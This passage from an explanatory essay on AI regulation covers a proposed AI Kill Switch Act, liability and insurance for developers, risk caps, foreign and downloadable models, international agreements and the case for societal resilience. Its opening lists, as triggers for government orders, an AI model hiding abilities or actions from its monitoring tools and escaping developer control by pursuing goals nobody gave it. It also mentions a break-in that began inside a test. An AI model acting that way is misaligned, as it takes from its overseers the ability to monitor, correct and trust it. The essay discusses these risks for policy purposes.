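- It behaved in a way nobody intended and caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- It hid an ability or action from the tools that monitor it.
- It escaped its developer's control, for instance by pursuing a goal nobody had given it.

The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court.

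The bill would let the government make a company stop selling a model, but only after something had gone wrong, not when the model merely looked dangerous in testing. It might not even have covered the Hugging Face break-in that preceded it by days. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the break-in began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released.

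The revenue requirement leaves another gap, because a new model has earned nothing in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the bill would exempt the newest systems during their first months on sale. The department could fix this, since the bill requires it to update the definitions within 90 days and every year after that. The definition of losing control, by contrast, is too broad. AI agents often pursue goals that nobody quite intended, so an official who disliked a company might easily find a reason to act against it.

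The penalty for defying an order would be up to $20 million a day. Anthropic's revenue was about $183 million a day in the third quarter. If an order closed its whole business, the company would lose less money by paying the fine than by obeying. The fine alone is therefore too small to make the company obey. But the attorney general could also ask a court to enforce the order, and managers who defied the court could go to jail.

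In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ends in early January, when unfinished bills expire. Democrats will then have a House majority and Lieu will join the leadership, which improves the chances of a new version if this one fails.

Other proposals go further. A Senate draft would impose a duty of care on developers and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Senator Bernie Sanders and his allies want to ban superintelligence permanently and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

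Whether a federal law overrides state laws matters as much as what it requires. A bipartisan House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from adding new duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. In November, one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed keeping state laws that protect people better than the federal one. Under the original version of the bill, a weak federal law could replace stronger state laws.

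### Making developers pay for risk

A government can make companies pay for the harm they cause instead of telling them what to do. Under a negligence rule, victims must usually show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the company pays even if it was careful, so it has a reason to look for precautions that no court would have thought to require.

Liability works well for ordinary accidents because it gives developers a financial reason to reduce risk without requiring officials to know which tests are worthwhile. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in damage, and the developer would have to pay for all of it. The developer's expected bill is $100 million. If extra testing costing $40 million would halve the risk, it would cut that bill by $50 million, leaving the developer $10 million better off on average.

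The incentive weakens once the damage exceeds what the company owns. In the hypothetical launch, even a perfect court could collect only one cent for each dollar of harm. Economists call a company that can't pay for all the harm it causes "judgment-proof".

As a partial solution, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts could add punitive damages after smaller accidents that reveal a risk of something much worse. Suppose a flaw in a system has a one in 10,000 chance of causing $100 trillion in harm, which is an expected loss of $10 billion. The same flaw has a 10% chance of causing a limited accident. If courts would charge the developer an extra $100 billion after the limited accident, its expected payment would equal the full $10 billion. If the chance of catastrophe were 1% instead,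 the extra damages would have to be $10 trillion, and a company worth $1 trillion would again be unable to pay. The method also fails if the catastrophe comes without a smaller accident first.

Weil would also require developers to carry insurance. An insurer charges a risky company more before anyone gets hurt, and can insist on inspections. American nuclear reactor operators already have to carry insurance under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, and after a serious accident they must all contribute to a shared pool. The insurance and the pool together now provide about $16 billion. Each operator therefore has a financial reason to care about the others' safety, and AI developers would too if they shared a pool.

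But insurers price only the losses they have to cover. A policy with a $50 billion limit would cost at least $500 million if the insurer saw a 1% chance of having to pay it all. That would be a useful incentive, but it is only 0.05% of the $1 trillion expected loss in the hypothetical launch. Insurers would also have to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened. The nuclear law caps operators' liability at $16 billion and leaves Congress to decide what to do about losses above that.

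A government can instead limit the risk directly. The AI Futures Project has described a system in which outside assessors estimate each company's chance of causing a catastrophe and the government sets a maximum. In the scenario that Gan uses, this reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. The assessors would face the same uncertainty as insurers, but a limit doesn't depend on whether the company could pay for the damage afterward.

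### Foreign developers and models anyone can download

National rules can bind foreign developers that want to sell in the country. The EU AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever it trained the model. A Chinese developer that sells only at home can ignore the Act. A developer can also use distillation to stay below a rule's computing threshold, because copying a stronger model takes far less computing power than building one independently.

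Models that anyone can download are harder to control because the developer can't shut down copies on other people's computers, and an order to withdraw the model wouldn't remove those copies. To control these models, a government has to act before release. The AI Kill Switch Act covers companies that provide a system through a hosted service or something similar, so it might not cover a developer that only posts files for download.

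Governments could cover more developers by agreeing on common rules, as several leaders proposed in late 2026. On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework with independent oversight within a year, Al Jazeera reported. A week later, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI, disclosure of risks and independent checks.

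Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. It promises outside testing "where appropriate" but sets no common limit on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web. At an AI summit in India in February, the US delegation had argued for "the rejection of global governance", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

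Countries face much the same problem as companies, since each may fear that it alone will keep its word. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, partly solved this by restricting trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out. An AI treaty could restrict sales of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. But the ozone treaty had American support and dealt with products that industry could replace. A government that thinks AI will decide the balance of power has much more to lose by joining.

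### The case against strict rules

Rules can protect large companies from competition. If complying costs $10 million a year, that is 2% of revenue for a company earning $500 million, but about 0.015% for Anthropic at its third-quarter revenue rate. The state laws limit this effect by exempting smaller companies from most duties. But a well-funded start-up could train a dangerous model before it earned $500 million, while it was still exempt from those duties.

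The Trump administration also objects to differing state laws, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime." This is partly true because companies must learn each state's definitions and forms. But a company that reports every incident within New York's 72-hour deadline will also meet California's 15-day deadline. The objection would be much stronger if states began to set conflicting limits on what models may do.

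A strict rule could also delay useful products, and officials may misjudge the danger. The June export controls took two models away from everyone. A rule that required months of testing might similarly keep models from medical researchers and people defending computer networks, and any discoveries they missed as a result would go unnoticed.

The argument about China depends on how strict the rule is. Disclosure laws like California's take almost no time away from training, so they are unlikely to erase American companies' average lead of seven months over Chinese developers. A single three-month delay would cut that lead to four months. If the rule delayed every new generation of models by three months, the lead could be gone by the third generation, unless Chinese developers also slowed down because they had less to copy. A government that wants rules this strict needs either an agreement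 with China or a good reason to think that falling behind is less dangerous than racing.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan doubt that controlling developers should be the main defense. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that people and organizations will determine how fast AI changes society. They think AI could automate AI research but don't assume this would lead to superintelligence. They call for institutional reform and describe societal resilience as the most neglected defense against AI's risks.

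Resilience means society can withstand an attack or accident and recover from it. For example, hospitals could keep backup systems that work without a network, and companies that make DNA to order could screen their customers more carefully. These measures help against any developer's model, including a foreign or downloadable one, and no rival has to agree to them. They would be useful even if forecasts of superintelligence turn out to be wrong.

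Resilience measures would do less against an AI that could defeat many defenses at once, which is the danger that worries people who want to slow development. Resilience also takes time to build. Anyone will be able to download a model comparable to today's best in about four months, but a hospital might need a year to replace its software. So even people who put resilience first have a reason to want slower progress.
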